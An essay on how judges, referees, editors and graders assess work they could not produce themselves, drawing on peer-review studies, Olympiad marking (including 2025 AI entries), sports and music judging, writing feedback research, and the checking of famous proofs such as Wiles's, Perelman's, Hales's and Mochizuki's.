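Journals this selective reject nearly everything. If they accepted 6 per cent of submissions by lottery, the chance of rejecting all 14 of the most cited papers would be 0.94¹⁴, or about 42 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with editors who did no worse than a lottery on those papers. They should have done better, though, given how well they did elsewhere, and because appearing in a famous journal would have helped any accepted paper gain citations. Siler and colleagues suggest that peer review may have trouble recognising unconventional or outstanding work. Or perhaps nobody could have foreseen which good papers would become the most cited, since that depends partly on what other researchers do next.

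Two studies outside the elite medical journals also found that rejected papers received fewer citations on average. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compares each rejected paper with others in the journal that eventually published it, which removes much of the difference in prestige. The rejected papers had 40.3 per cent as many citations as the median paper in that journal. In *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, papers rejected by a journal of social simulation averaged 13.7 citations after other journals published them, compared with 34.4 for the papers it accepted. Most of the rejected papers appeared in journals with a higher impact factor, so prestige does not explain that gap.

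### Marking at the Mathematical Olympiad

Journals have to wait years for citations, which don't show whether a paper was right. Graders at a mathematics contest can determine within days whether a solution is correct, because the organisers choose problems they already know how to solve.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, each of the six problems is worth seven points. The host country appoints mathematicians called coordinators, who prepare a marking scheme for each problem, and the jury of team leaders approves it. The scheme lists the points for partial progress, such as proving a particular lemma. Each country's leader and deputy read their own students' scripts, and the coordinators for each problem read them separately. The two sides then meet to agree on a mark. If they can't, senior coordinators try to settle the dispute, and if that fails, the jury decides.

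Leaders look for merit in their students' work, including merit hidden in untidy notes or an unusual method. Coordinators look for gaps, and they see scripts from many countries on the same problem, so they can apply one standard to all of them. Because leaders and coordinators have different incentives when they discuss a mark, the procedure should be good at catching marks that are too low. It is less certain to catch marks that are too high, because a leader gains nothing by pointing out a gap that the coordinators have missed.

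The marking scheme greatly affects what grading requires. Probably few graders could solve the hardest problem under contest conditions, and experts had failed to solve the 1988 problem before students solved it. A grader who has studied a correct solution for a day knows where the difficult step is and which shortcuts fail. But if a student takes a completely different route, the graders have to check the proof almost as a referee would.

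### Olympiad marks for AI systems

Coordinators at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) officially graded Google DeepMind's solutions by the same criteria as the students' and awarded them 35 of the 42 points, exactly the gold-medal threshold. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, confirmed the score but said the IMO could not validate how AI companies had obtained their results, including how much computing power they used or whether people had helped.

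OpenAI also announced 35 points that year, but it had asked three former Olympiad medallists to grade its solutions. Each marked them independently, and OpenAI reported that they then all agreed on the scores. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's effort, objected that no one could claim a medal without the official marking scheme, which the organisers had not published. Luong worked for a competitor, but his objection was reasonable, since one point fewer would have meant a silver medal instead of gold.

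OpenAI's graders may well have been right. OpenAI published the solutions, so other mathematicians could look for errors, and the marking scheme matters much less for a complete proof than for a partial one. But this kind of grading is weaker than the official procedure because the company chooses the judges, and they know whose work they are marking. The official coordinators do not work for the entrant, and they mark hundreds of other scripts on the same problem.

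Human judges for MathArena, a project run by academic researchers, graded publicly available models on the same six problems. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received 13 points. This does not contradict the companies' results, because the scores of 35 came from different, unreleased systems.

Neither of the two entries that scored 35 points solved the sixth problem, while five students had perfect scores. The work graders judged in 2025 may therefore have been better than they could have produced under contest conditions, but it was not better than the work of the best teenagers.

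### Do judges make larger errors on better performances?

In *Judging the Judges* (2018), Sandro Heiniger and Hugues Mercier analysed a large sample of marks from international panels in diving, dressage, figure skating, aerial skiing, snowboarding, gymnastics, ski jumping and synchronised swimming. In every sport except dressage, judges' errors followed a regular curve, and the judges agreed more closely about the best athletes. If judging depended on being able to do the task, errors should instead grow as performances move further beyond the judge's own ability.

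These results mostly measure agreement, because a judge's "error" was usually the distance between her mark and the panel's median mark. If a whole panel overrated a famous skater, its judges would appear to have made no error. The results still count against the simple idea that judges assess a performance poorly when it is far above anything they could do.

The scoring system may explain much of the pattern. A gymnast's execution mark starts at 10, and judges subtract points for faults. Suppose every fault costs 0.1 points and a judge notices each one 80 per cent of the time. For a routine with 20 faults, chance alone gives her deductions a standard deviation of

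0.1 × √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18.

The judge's typical error is 0.09 for a routine with 5 faults, half what it is for the worse routine. She is no better at spotting faults in the better routine, but it has fewer for her to miss.

Choosing a winner can still be hard when judges' errors are smaller. In the same model, a judge would almost always rank a routine with 20 faults above one with 30, but would rank a routine with 5 faults above one with 6 only about three times in four, counting ties as half. Judges can therefore agree more closely on the best athletes' marks and still struggle to rank those athletes correctly, much as the two NeurIPS committees struggled to agree on the best papers.

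Dressage is an exception. Heiniger and Mercier concluded that its judges disagree about what makes a good performance. Averaging more marks would produce a steadier score, but riders still would not know which idea of good riding it represents.

### The order of play at a piano competition

Judges can also share an error that has nothing to do with their ability. In *Expert Opinion and Compensation* (2003), Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours studied the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels, where twelve finalists play over six evenings in an order drawn by lot. Pianists who played at the beginning tended to finish lower than those who played later, although a random order should make no difference to the average ranking over many competitions.

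One plausible reason is that all the finalists play a new concerto written for the competition, which the jury hears for the first time on the opening night and knows much better by the end of the week. Jurors may also be reluctant to give their highest marks before hearing the other finalists. The jurors are distinguished musicians, and several could presumably have played the concerto themselves, but that ability would not solve either problem.

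Ginsburgh and van Ours then used the draw to test whether a high ranking helps a career. Pianists who ranked higher because of a lucky slot went on to have more successful careers, though they should have gained nothing from the slot later if the jury merely recognised talent. The ranking therefore caused some of the success it seemed to predict, as Hardy's approval did for Ramanujan.

### Why a contest is easier to judge

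The reference solution is probably the contest grader's most useful advantage over a referee when the work exceeds the grader's own ability. The grader knows from it that the argument can work and only has to check whether this student's version does.

A contest coordinator who has read eighty attempts at one problem knows the common mistakes and can compare a doubtful script with others that have the same gap. A journal referee usually sees a single answer to a question that nobody else has tried to answer. Setting everyone the same problem also makes a marker's severity easier to correct, because a harsh marker's average will be lower than other markers' averages on the same set of work.

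Having several judges also helps, up to a limit set by the errors they share. Suppose each judge's own error has a standard deviation of 1, and an error shared by the whole panel has a standard deviation of 0.5. A single judge's total error is then about 1.12. Averaging nine judges' scores reduces it to 0.60, but adding more judges can never bring it below 0.5. The piano jury's unfamiliarity with a new concerto is a source of shared error. An Olympiad jury could introduce another by approving a marking scheme that contains a mistake.

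All of this depends on organisers who understand the task well enough to set it. They can prepare a reference solution to an Olympiad problem because somebody has already solved it, but cannot do so for an open research question.

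## Editors who select or improve work they could not write

A contest grader can usually compare a student's solution with a correct one, but an editor reading a first novel has no correct version to compare it with, and nobody can prove that her opinion of it is mistaken. Besides judging work, she chooses which work to publish, finds faults in drafts, and proposes changes that would improve them.

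Proposing changes seems to need the most writing ability, because a good replacement for a bad paragraph is itself good writing. Choosing between two finished novels seems to need the least, because the editor writes nothing.

How much ability an editor needs to find faults depends on how far they take the criticism. *Understanding the Effects of Receiving Peer Feedback for Text Revision* (Patchan and Schunn, 2016) uses a model of revision in which a writer detects a problem, diagnoses it and then selects a fix. "I got bored in chapter four" is detection, which any attentive reader can manage. "We already know who the thief is" is a diagnosis, and "move the confession to chapter nine" is a fix. An editor who can only detect problems, or only detect and diagnose them, may still be useful if the author can do the rest.

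### Forecasting which circus acts will succeed

In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) tested whether people who make things are better at choosing among other people's work. In circuses, creators devise new acts and managers decide which ones go into a show. Berg asked 339 circus professionals to watch videos of new acts and predict how the public would respond.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, 177 of the circus professionals were creators, 120 were managers and 42 did both jobs. Another 150 people from outside the circus made forecasts. Each person watched 10 of 100 videos and estimated what percentage of the public would like each act, share the video and go to see the performance. Berg then showed one video each to 13,248 members of the public, about 130 viewers per act. Viewers rated the act, and could share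 the video and give the performers part of a small bonus that the viewers had earned.

According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations*, creators forecast the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than managers did. Managers did no better than outsiders, and on one measure did worse. People who did both jobs were less accurate than creators but more accurate than managers.

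Lee (2016) reports that most of the managers had once been creators themselves. They had presumably been able to make an act, and may have lacked only recent practice, so the finding is weaker evidence than it seems to be that an editor should be able to write. Berg's explanation is that creators regularly search for unfamiliar ways in which an idea could work, while managers mostly compare ideas with what has succeeded before. As a result, managers undervalued acts that departed from circus convention, and some of those acts were among the most popular.

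A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Berg randomly assigned people either to think up new products or to write criteria for evaluating them. Everyone then ranked four product ideas that consumers had already rated. Those who had thought up products were more likely to rank the best idea first. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally creative, so the difference came from the task they had just done rather than from their creative ability.

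However, the best of the four ideas was also highly novel. If thinking up products simply makes people fonder of novelty, it would have produced the same result, but it would have made their rankings worse if the novel idea had been bad. The published abstract, quoted in Maital's *Which Creative Idea Will Succeed?* (2016), rightly says only that the creators' advantage "may be tied" to this kind of thinking.

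### Why makers misjudge their own work

The creators' advantage disappeared when they forecast the success of their own acts, which they overrated. Pride is the obvious reason. Another is probably that creators know what an act is meant to achieve and may see that instead of what is on the video. Something similar happens in writing. *Understanding the benefits of providing peer feedback* (Patchan and Schunn, 2015) cites research in which writers found errors harder to see in their own texts than in other people's, because they mentally corrected the errors as they read.

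Past success can make the problem worse. INSEAD Knowledge reports that creators with a strong record were especially bad at assessing acts, probably because they were overconfident. According to Berg's abstract, the creators' advantage over managers shrank when their own poor ideas had succeeded anyway. Those successes apparently misled them about what audiences like.

Authors may still be able to rank their own work. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013) mentions an analysis of Beethoven's comments on his own compositions that found him a reasonably accurate judge. An author who overrates everything she writes by the same amount will still put her poems in the right order. But she may be wrong that her best poem deserves publication, and she needs an editor to judge that.

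### Publishers and advertisers

The most familiar evidence about publishers is anecdotal. Twelve publishers turned down the first Harry Potter novel before Bloomsbury accepted it, according to Quartz's *The best judge of your ideas isn’t your boss—it’s your co-workers*. The story shows that experienced editors can miss a very popular book, but not that they choose badly in general, because nobody tells stories about the thousands of manuscripts they rejected that readers would also have disliked. Publishers, like elite medical journals, reject nearly everything, so a rejection alone is weak evidence of poor taste.

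To measure editors' judgement, a researcher would need their sales forecasts for a batch of manuscripts and the actual sales of every one, including those they disliked. Advertising comes closer to this because companies run many adverts and can measure what each one sells. Hartnett and Kennedy (2017), in *How's Your Judgement?*, asked about 700 marketers, advertising creatives and research staff connected with one global consumer-goods company to predict which adverts would increase sales. Of around 2,200 predictions, 51 per cent were correct.

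If each question offered two options, that is about what they would have scored by guessing. The adverts may have been so similar in quality that anyone would have struggled to tell them apart. Still, these people choose adverts for a living, and some also make them. A novel's sales depend on many things besides the text, so editors probably can't predict them much better.

### How much expertise raters need

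Sales and audience ratings measure popularity, but a literary editor may care more about what other experts think. Creativity researchers often have experts rate a set of works independently and treat their pooled rating as the standard. Kaufman and colleagues compared experts' ratings with those of novices and of people in between, whom they call "quasi-experts". They ran two studies, on short stories and mousetraps, and summarised earlier ones on films and poems.

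| Work rated | Intermediate raters | Their correlation with experts | Novices' correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | users of a film website | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Poems | gifted novices | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Short stories | teachers and students of related subjects | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Mousetraps | first-year engineering students | 0.52 | 0.29 |

(The two figures for poems come from different studies.)

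The short stories are the most useful comparison for editors. College students wrote the 205 stories, and ten professional writers rated them as experts. English teachers' pooled ratings correlated at 0.86 with the professionals' ratings, and those of a group of students trained in creativity research correlated at 0.91. Some of the teachers and students may have written fiction, but they weren't chosen for it, and they ranked the stories much as the professionals did.

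An individual novice was much less useful than the table suggests, because the figure of 0.72 required 106 of them. Groups of ten novices had an average reliability of 0.53, while the ten writers had 0.93. The standard formula for the typical correlation between two single raters, given the reliability R of a group of ten, is

R / (10 − 9R),

which gives about 0.57 for two writers and 0.10 for two novices. One novice's opinion of a story therefore says very little about what the next novice will think, let alone an expert.

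Averaging the ratings of more novices can't remove a difference in taste between novices and experts. For the poems, more than 100 novices had a combined reliability of 0.94, so their average contained almost no random error, but its correlation with the experts' ratings was only 0.22. The novices as a group had a consistent view of which poems were creative, and the experts mostly didn't share it. An editor of a poetry magazine therefore has to decide which group to please.

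Kaufman and colleagues conclude from the mousetraps that engineering requires more expertise to judge than fiction does. That may be true, but the study used only five mousetraps. If the correlations were calculated across those five designs, as they appear to have been, a value of 0.52 is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to an almost perfect positive one. The more believable finding is that even novices roughly agreed with the engineers on how well each trap would work (a correlation of 0.79), which suggests that people can judge whether a mousetrap is likely to work without being able to design one.

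People who can produce a kind of work don't always agree when they judge it, either. In a study of children's musical compositions that Kaufman and colleagues describe, teachers agreed with one another and with music theorists, but the three composers disagreed so much that the researcher could not use their ratings. Three people are too few to support a conclusion about composers in general. Perhaps each had a strong idea of how the music should go, which might help in writing music but make it harder to assess someone else's.

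All these studies measure agreement with experts, not accuracy. The stories were also probably worse than what the professionals could have written, so the results don't show that an English teacher would still agree with good writers about a story better than any of them could write.

### Students who comment on each other's drafts

Some of the best evidence on the other two tasks, finding faults and proposing changes, comes from university courses in which students comment on each other's essays. Patchan and Schunn studied a large introductory psychology course where students wrote three pages on whether a news website had reported a psychological study accurately. The researchers used admission-test scores and grades in composition courses to divide students into stronger and weaker writers, then randomly assigned 189 students to receive comments from either four stronger writers or four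 weaker ones. The reviews were anonymous, and neither writer nor reviewer knew the other's ability.

Each author received about 40 comments whether the reviewers were stronger or weaker writers, but the content differed. Reviewers who were stronger writers criticised high-level matters, such as the argument, the evidence and the clarity of the main idea, more often. They also described more problems in the weaker authors' drafts than in the stronger authors' (10.7 against 8.5), while reviewers who were weaker writers described about the same number in both (7.3 and 8.0). Patchan and Schunn (2015), who analysed the same course from the reviewers' side, also found that weaker writers gave more praise.

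The weaker writers may have described no more problems in bad drafts than in good ones because they had a fixed idea of how many faults a polite review should mention, rather than because they couldn't tell the drafts apart. In an earlier study that the 2015 paper discusses, a course instructor also described no more problems in poor essays than in good ones, though the instructor could surely tell the difference.

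The results on proposed changes are less clear. If proposing changes is the part of reviewing that most requires the ability to write well, stronger writers should have had their largest advantage there. In the 2016 analysis, stronger writers described significantly more high-level problems than weaker writers but did not offer significantly more solutions to them. The 2015 paper counted comments differently and found that stronger writers offered more of both. Neither analysis measured the quality of the solutions, except through what the recipients did with them.

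Two experts in teaching writing compared each author's first and second drafts and decided whether each revision had improved the essay. For high-level criticisms, the results were:

| Author and reviewers | Criticisms received | Share the author acted on | Share of those revisions that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker author, weaker reviewers | 12.4 | 38% | 30% |
| Weaker author, stronger reviewers | 15.7 | 27% | 20% |
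| Stronger author, weaker reviewers | 11.7 | 29% | 22% |
| Stronger author, stronger reviewers | 14.0 | 33% | 29% |

Multiplying across each row gives roughly the number of useful revisions per essay. Weaker authors made about 1.4 after comments from weaker reviewers and 0.8 after comments from stronger ones. For stronger authors the figures were 0.7 and 1.3, though the differences behind those two numbers could be due to chance. The stronger reviewers found more faults, but perhaps the weaker authors couldn't follow their advice or didn't have the skill to carry it out.

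An earlier study in another course, *The effects of skill diversity on commenting and revisions* (Patchan, Hawk and colleagues, 2012), suggests the opposite. It found that weaker writers acted on a larger share of the comments they got from stronger reviewers. But it compared only 20 strong and 18 weak writers, at a more selective university. Its weaker writers averaged 533 on the verbal section of the admissions test, against 489 in the later study, so they may have been better able to use demanding advice. Wu and Schunn also say that research is mixed on whether better performers give more useful feedback.

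Authors' opinions of an editor's advice are not enough to show whether it helped. Strijbos's *Peer feedback content and sender's competence level* reports an experiment with 89 graduate students. Students considered detailed comments from a highly competent peer more adequate but felt worse after reading them. Those who received feedback from a less competent peer did better on a later test. Students' ratings of the feedback did not correlate with their performance.

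Some failures to find faults probably have little to do with ability. Patchan and Schunn's 2015 paper cites an experiment in which students made significantly more large-scale revisions after eight minutes of instruction on how to make them. Eight minutes is too short to make anyone a much better writer. The students had apparently thought that revising meant correcting small errors.

Commenting also seems to improve the commenter's own writing. Yang and Schunn (2026) cite a study in which giving feedback improved students' own work, after controlling for their initial ability, but receiving feedback did not. A good editor who writes well may therefore have learned to write partly by editing.

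Several weaker reviewers can also make up for one another's limits. Patchan and colleagues cite work by Kwangsu Cho and Christian Schunn in which students improved more with feedback from peers than from an instructor. Comments from four reviewers add up instead of being averaged like ratings, so one perceptive remark is useful even if the other three reviewers missed the problem. The author still has to recognise which remark that is.

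### Maxwell Perkins and *The Great Gatsby*

In 1924 F. Scott Fitzgerald sent the typescript of *The Great Gatsby* to Maxwell Perkins, his editor at Scribner's. Perkins had worked as a newspaper reporter but had never published a novel. In a letter that November he praised the book highly, but he also wrote that Gatsby was too vague for readers to picture, that they would wonder where his money came from, and that most of his past came out in one long account near the end.

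Perkins suggested giving Gatsby some distinctive physical traits, dropping hints about his business, and letting the truth about his past emerge gradually. Fitzgerald admitted in reply that he had not known what Gatsby looked like or did for a living. He then rewrote parts of the book in proof and moved some of Gatsby's history to an earlier chapter. The letters survive, and Cambridge University Press published the unrevised version as *Trimalchio* in 2000, so readers can compare it with the final novel.

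Perkins found and diagnosed the problems and said roughly what kind of change would help, but left Fitzgerald to write the new passages. Dividing the work this way is probably how an editor can improve a book that she could not have come close to writing herself. It works only if the author can carry out the advice, as Fitzgerald could and some of the psychology students apparently could not.

A single case like this can show that such help is possible, and Fitzgerald's reply is unusually good evidence that Perkins's letter caused some of the changes. But one case can't show how often editors' advice improves a book, and we only look at this exchange because the novel became famous. We also don't know what Fitzgerald would have changed on his own, or whether Perkins could have written a good novel if he had tried.

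The case doesn't show that the published version is better, because most readers who compare the two already know which one is the classic. A fairer test would give each version to people who had read neither, but it would still measure only their preference.

### Mistakes that nobody discovers

*The Great Gatsby* sold less well than Fitzgerald's first two novels when it came out in 1925, and its reputation grew mainly after his death. Judged by its early sales, Perkins had overrated the book, but few people would say so now. A referee who approves a false lemma is wrong whatever anyone thinks at the time, but whether an editor judged a novel correctly can depend on whom one asks and when.

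Even with an agreed standard, an editor would learn much less from the work she rejects than from the work she accepts. Many of the papers that journals reject appear elsewhere, but a rejected novel may never be published.

Suppose an editor receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which 10 are outstanding, and publishes 20. Five of the outstanding ones are fairly conventional, and she recognises them all. The other five are unlike anything she has published, and she rejects them. A quarter of her list is then outstanding, compared with 1 per cent of what she received, so she has good reason to think her judgement is excellent. She couldn't tell from her list that she had missed half of the best work, and if other publishers share her taste, she couldn't tell from their lists either.

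An editor could find out how the manuscripts she rejects would have done by publishing a few of them at random, though few publishers would want to pay for that. Berg put every circus act in front of an audience, including those the managers would have turned down, so he could show that managers undervalued novel acts.

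## Human proofs that strained the referees

Readers may never agree on whether Perkins's letter improved *The Great Gatsby*. A mathematical proof is either correct or not, but sometimes very few people can follow it well enough to tell. These four proofs came from mathematicians at or near the top of their fields, and hardly anyone else could have produced them.

| Claimed proof | Main checkers | Time | Result |
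|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Wiles, Fermat's Last Theorem, 1993 | six referees | about two months to find a gap, a year more to get around it | accepted by 1995 |
| Grigori Perelman, Poincaré conjecture, 2002–03 | three pairs of mathematicians | over three years | accepted by 2006 |
| Thomas Hales, Kepler conjecture, 1998 | twelve referees, then a formal-proof project | four years, then more than eleven | formal proof in 2014 |
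| Shinichi Mochizuki, abc conjecture, 2012 | the journal's referees, two outside critics, then a team of about twelve | fourteen years so far | published, but most experts do not accept it |

### Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy

xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

if n is greater than 2. Wiles, a British mathematician at Princeton, worked on it for seven years, mostly in secret. On 23 June 1993, as Freiberger and Thomas (2023) recount in *A very old problem turns 30!*, he announced a proof at the end of a series of lectures in Cambridge.

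According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke*, the editor of *Inventiones Mathematicae* divided Andrew Wiles's 200-page manuscript on Fermat's Last Theorem among six referees. One of them, Wiles's Princeton colleague Nick Katz, spent two months checking his part step by step with the French mathematician Luc Illusie.

Katz emailed Wiles whenever he could not follow a step, and Wiles usually cleared it up quickly. That August, Katz asked about a bound on the size of an object called a Selmer group, and Wiles could not satisfy him. Wiles had extended a recent method for finding such bounds. The method requires a family of related elements called an Euler system, and Wiles had not shown that his construction produced one.

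Katz had missed this earlier in 1993, when Wiles taught a graduate course on the same part of the proof so that Katz could check it. He probably noticed it the second time because he was reading line by line and could demand a reason for each step.

Katz only had to see that Wiles's argument did not establish the bound on the Selmer group, and to keep asking about it. He did not need to know how to prove the bound, or even whether it was true. A referee who can't fill a gap can ask the author to fill it. If the author can't either, the proof is incomplete, even if the theorem is true.

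Repairing the proof was much harder. Wiles worked on it alone for months and then with Richard Taylor, a former student who had been one of the referees. In September 1994 Wiles found a working argument by returning to an approach he had abandoned. Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*, points out that their new argument avoids the gap rather than closing it. Katz had therefore found a flaw that neither he nor Wiles repaired directly. This is weak evidence about whether other number theorists could have repaired it, because Wiles did not release the manuscript while he was working on the problem.

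*Annals of Mathematics* published the corrected proof in 1995. Few number theorists still doubted the theorem by September 2026, when, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic said that its AI model Claude had translated a simplified version of the proof into 13 million lines of Lean code in 11 days.

### Perelman and the Poincaré conjecture

The Poincaré conjecture states that a finite three-dimensional space with no edge is a three-dimensional sphere, up to stretching and bending, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Between November 2002 and July 2003, the Russian mathematician Perelman posted three papers online in which he claimed to prove this and a much more general conjecture. They totalled fewer than 70 pages. He never submitted them to a journal, so no editor appointed referees, and other mathematicians had to organise the checking themselves.

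Bruce Kleiner and John Lott posted their first notes on Perelman's proof in June 2003. In *Notes on Perelman's papers* (2006), they describe his arguments as concise and sometimes sketchy, and they identify incorrect statements and incomplete arguments. They found that all of these problems could be corrected using Perelman's own methods.

In 2004 Kleiner, Lott, John Morgan and Gang Tian went through the second paper in detail at a workshop in Princeton. Morgan and Tian write in *Ricci Flow and the Poincare Conjecture*, their book-length account, that the workshop did much to convince them that the proof was complete and correct. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published a third account, of more than 300 pages, in the *Asian Journal of Mathematics* in 2006.

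These accounts led to a dispute over credit. In *Structures of Three-Manifolds*, the geometer Shing-Tung Yau called Cao and Zhu's account the first complete one and described Kleiner and Lott's notes as still sketchy in important places. Yau was hardly neutral, since he was an editor of the journal and had supervised Cao's doctorate. Cao and Zhu later acknowledged that they had reproduced an argument from Kleiner and Lott's notes. They also gave their December 2006 version a more modest title, *Hamilton-Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture and the Geometrization Conjecture*. (Richard Hamilton had developed the method that Perelman completed.)

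Three full accounts are weaker evidence than three independent checks would be. Morgan and Tian consulted Kleiner and Lott's notes "countless times", so a mistake in the notes could have spread to their book. But each pair had to write out steps that Perelman had left out, which is a much harder test of understanding than reading a proof and agreeing with it. The rivalry also gave each pair a reason to look for faults in the other accounts.

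Some errors still got through. In 2015 Morgan and Tian corrected a section of their book after Abbas Bahri found a counterexample to one of its estimates. The mistake was in their write-up, and the theorem still held after the correction.

By August 2006 the International Mathematical Union was confident enough to offer Perelman a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, which he declined.

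### Hales and the Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 (about 74 per cent) of space, the density of a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. They reduced the problem to a finite but very long list of local arrangements and used computers to rule out every exception. The proof consisted of a long text and, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), three major pieces of computer code.

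*Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees for Hales's proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that after four years they were "99%" sure it was correct. They had found no fatal error but could not certify the whole proof. They could read the text but not repeat the calculations by hand, and checking that the programs did what Hales said was a separate and exhausting job. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy.

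It is hard to know what 99 per cent meant here, since nobody had a record of similar proofs to compare with it. Small risks also add up in a proof like this. Suppose it depends on 5,000 separate calculations and each has a one in 100,000 chance of containing an undetected error that matters. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰,

or about 5 per cent. A referee could spot-check dozens of the calculations without finding anything, and would have learned very little about the rest.

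In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. The original proof did not appear in full until 2006, and *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* lists errors found after publication. The Flyspeck team finished in August 2014. According to The Indian Express, Hales estimates that the work took about 20 person-years and produced around 500,000 lines of code.

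The formal proof is far easier to check than the original. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes a main argument that an ordinary computer can verify in about five hours, plus three large computations that can run separately. As with AI-written formal proofs, people still have to confirm that the code correctly states the conjecture, but they can do this by reading some definitions, whereas the twelve referees had to judge the entire proof.

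### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. Take 3 + 125 = 128. The primes that divide these numbers are 2, 3 and 5, whose product is 30, so c is much larger than the product. The conjecture says that this is rare. For any exponent above 1, only finitely many such sums have a c larger than the product raised to that exponent. (In the example, 30 to the power 1.4 is about 117, so 128 is one of the exceptions for that exponent.)

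Mochizuki, a respected mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers in 2012 that claimed a proof based on his own "inter-universal Teichmüller theory". The number theorist Ivan Fesenko, who later became one of the theory's strongest defenders, at first found the papers "impossible to understand", according to Scientific American's *Math Mystery*. Even specialists in neighbouring areas were baffled.

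The dispute came to centre on one inequality, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University and has long blogged about the case, described the difficulty in *Latest on abc* in December 2017. The corollary depends on Theorem 3.11, which takes five and a half pages to state. The theorem's proof is little more than an assertion that its claims follow from the definitions and references, and a reader has to get through nearly 500 pages to check that assertion.

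In March 2018, Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal that year, and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto to discuss their doubts with Mochizuki. Inference (2019) reports that neither side convinced the other.

Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified outline of the strategy that makes the objection easier to follow. He wants to bound a quantity h, called a height, by showing that h is equal to N times itself up to a small error. If N is 100 and the error is at most 50, for example, then

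100h ≤ h + 50,

so h is at most about 0.5. The two heights belong to different copies of the same number system, however, and somebody has to say how the scales of the two copies match. Scholze and Stix argued that matching them consistently requires a correction about as large as the factor N itself. In the example, the error would grow from 50 to about 100h. The inequality would then be true for every h and would bound nothing.

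Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had merged copies his theory keeps separate, and that the problem arises only in their simplified version. Neither they nor most other specialists accepted this.

In April 2020 two of Mochizuki's colleagues announced that *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* would publish his papers. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor, although a separate committee had handled the submission. In a post also called *Latest on abc*, Woit called it "completely unheard of" for a major journal to publish such a proof while experts maintained a public objection to it. The number theorist Kiran Kedlaya said that opinion had not changed much since 2018. The papers appeared in 2021.

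In May 2025, Joshi (2025) took a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*. He claims that Mochizuki's argument has a gap, that Scholze and Stix are also wrong, and that his own theory completes the proof. Woit wrote in comments under *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* that both Mochizuki and Scholze disagreed with Joshi. That October, Mochizuki (2025) again attributed the criticism to misunderstandings in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, and discussed Lean as a way to overcome them.

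Another group was already trying this. In March 2026, ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) revealed a project to formalise IUT that had been working in earnest since September 2024. Its five core members included Kedlaya and Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki who accepts the proof. About seven younger researchers also took part. Hoshi's job was to explain the theory to the others, particularly the route from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. After more than a year, he said, many of them still felt there was an "insurmountable wall" at that step.

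This is better evidence of a real problem than the 2018 meeting, because the team had time and a sympathetic expert to teach them. Some members were also inclined to give Mochizuki a hearing. Kedlaya, for example, thought Scholze and Stix's apparent contradiction came from a miscommunication.

Mochizuki maintained in April 2026 that the logic of the disputed part is "rather simple". He reported Lean code for it, but called it a skeleton that was not ready for release. The code covers only the last part of the argument for Corollary 3.12, starting from a strengthened version of Theorem 3.11, and his group was still writing code for the earlier part. Even if the existing code is correct, it can't yet show that the corollary follows from the original theorem.

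The LANA team published its report in July 2026. In *Various and Sundry* (2026), Woit concluded that the team had found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had pointed, and that the journal's refereeing had failed. A reader replied with passages in which the team disagrees with part of Scholze and Stix's objection. The team writes that the contradiction they found does not arise in the argument Mochizuki intends, which depends instead on a compatibility condition that is "not manifestly false" but for which the team has no proof.

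Nobody has refuted Mochizuki's strategy, but the burden of proof is on the author. By that standard the abc conjecture is still open, and most of the field sees it that way, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* of August 2026. Formalizing the proof in Lean may not end the dispute. The mathematician Timothy Chow pointed out in a 2025 comment on Woit's blog that a complete formal proof would settle the main question at once, but a failure to produce one would not. Mochizuki could always blame a failed attempt on the people who made it.

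### When checking worked

Wiles, Perelman and Hales all helped their checkers, though to very different degrees. Wiles answered Katz's questions and then admitted the gap. Hales spent more than a decade making his proof checkable by machine. Perelman did the least, but he lectured on his work in the United States in 2003 and took questions. Mochizuki has also answered critics, often at length, but he insists that nothing is missing from his proof, whereas Wiles agreed with Katz that a reason was missing from his. Asking the author can settle a doubt only if both sides can recognise an adequate answer.

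It also helped if people could check parts of the proof separately. Six referees could divide Wiles's manuscript among themselves, and the Flyspeck team could check the main argument separately from the computations. Mochizuki's disputed step depends on definitions spread over hundreds of pages, and the LANA team needed more than a year to isolate it. Dividing a proof is also risky, because a referee who reads only one chapter may not notice that another chapter misuses its result.

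Checking these proofs took far more time than referees normally have. The referees who missed most of the planted errors at the *BMJ* spent about two hours on each paper, while Katz and Illusie spent two months on one part of Wiles's paper.

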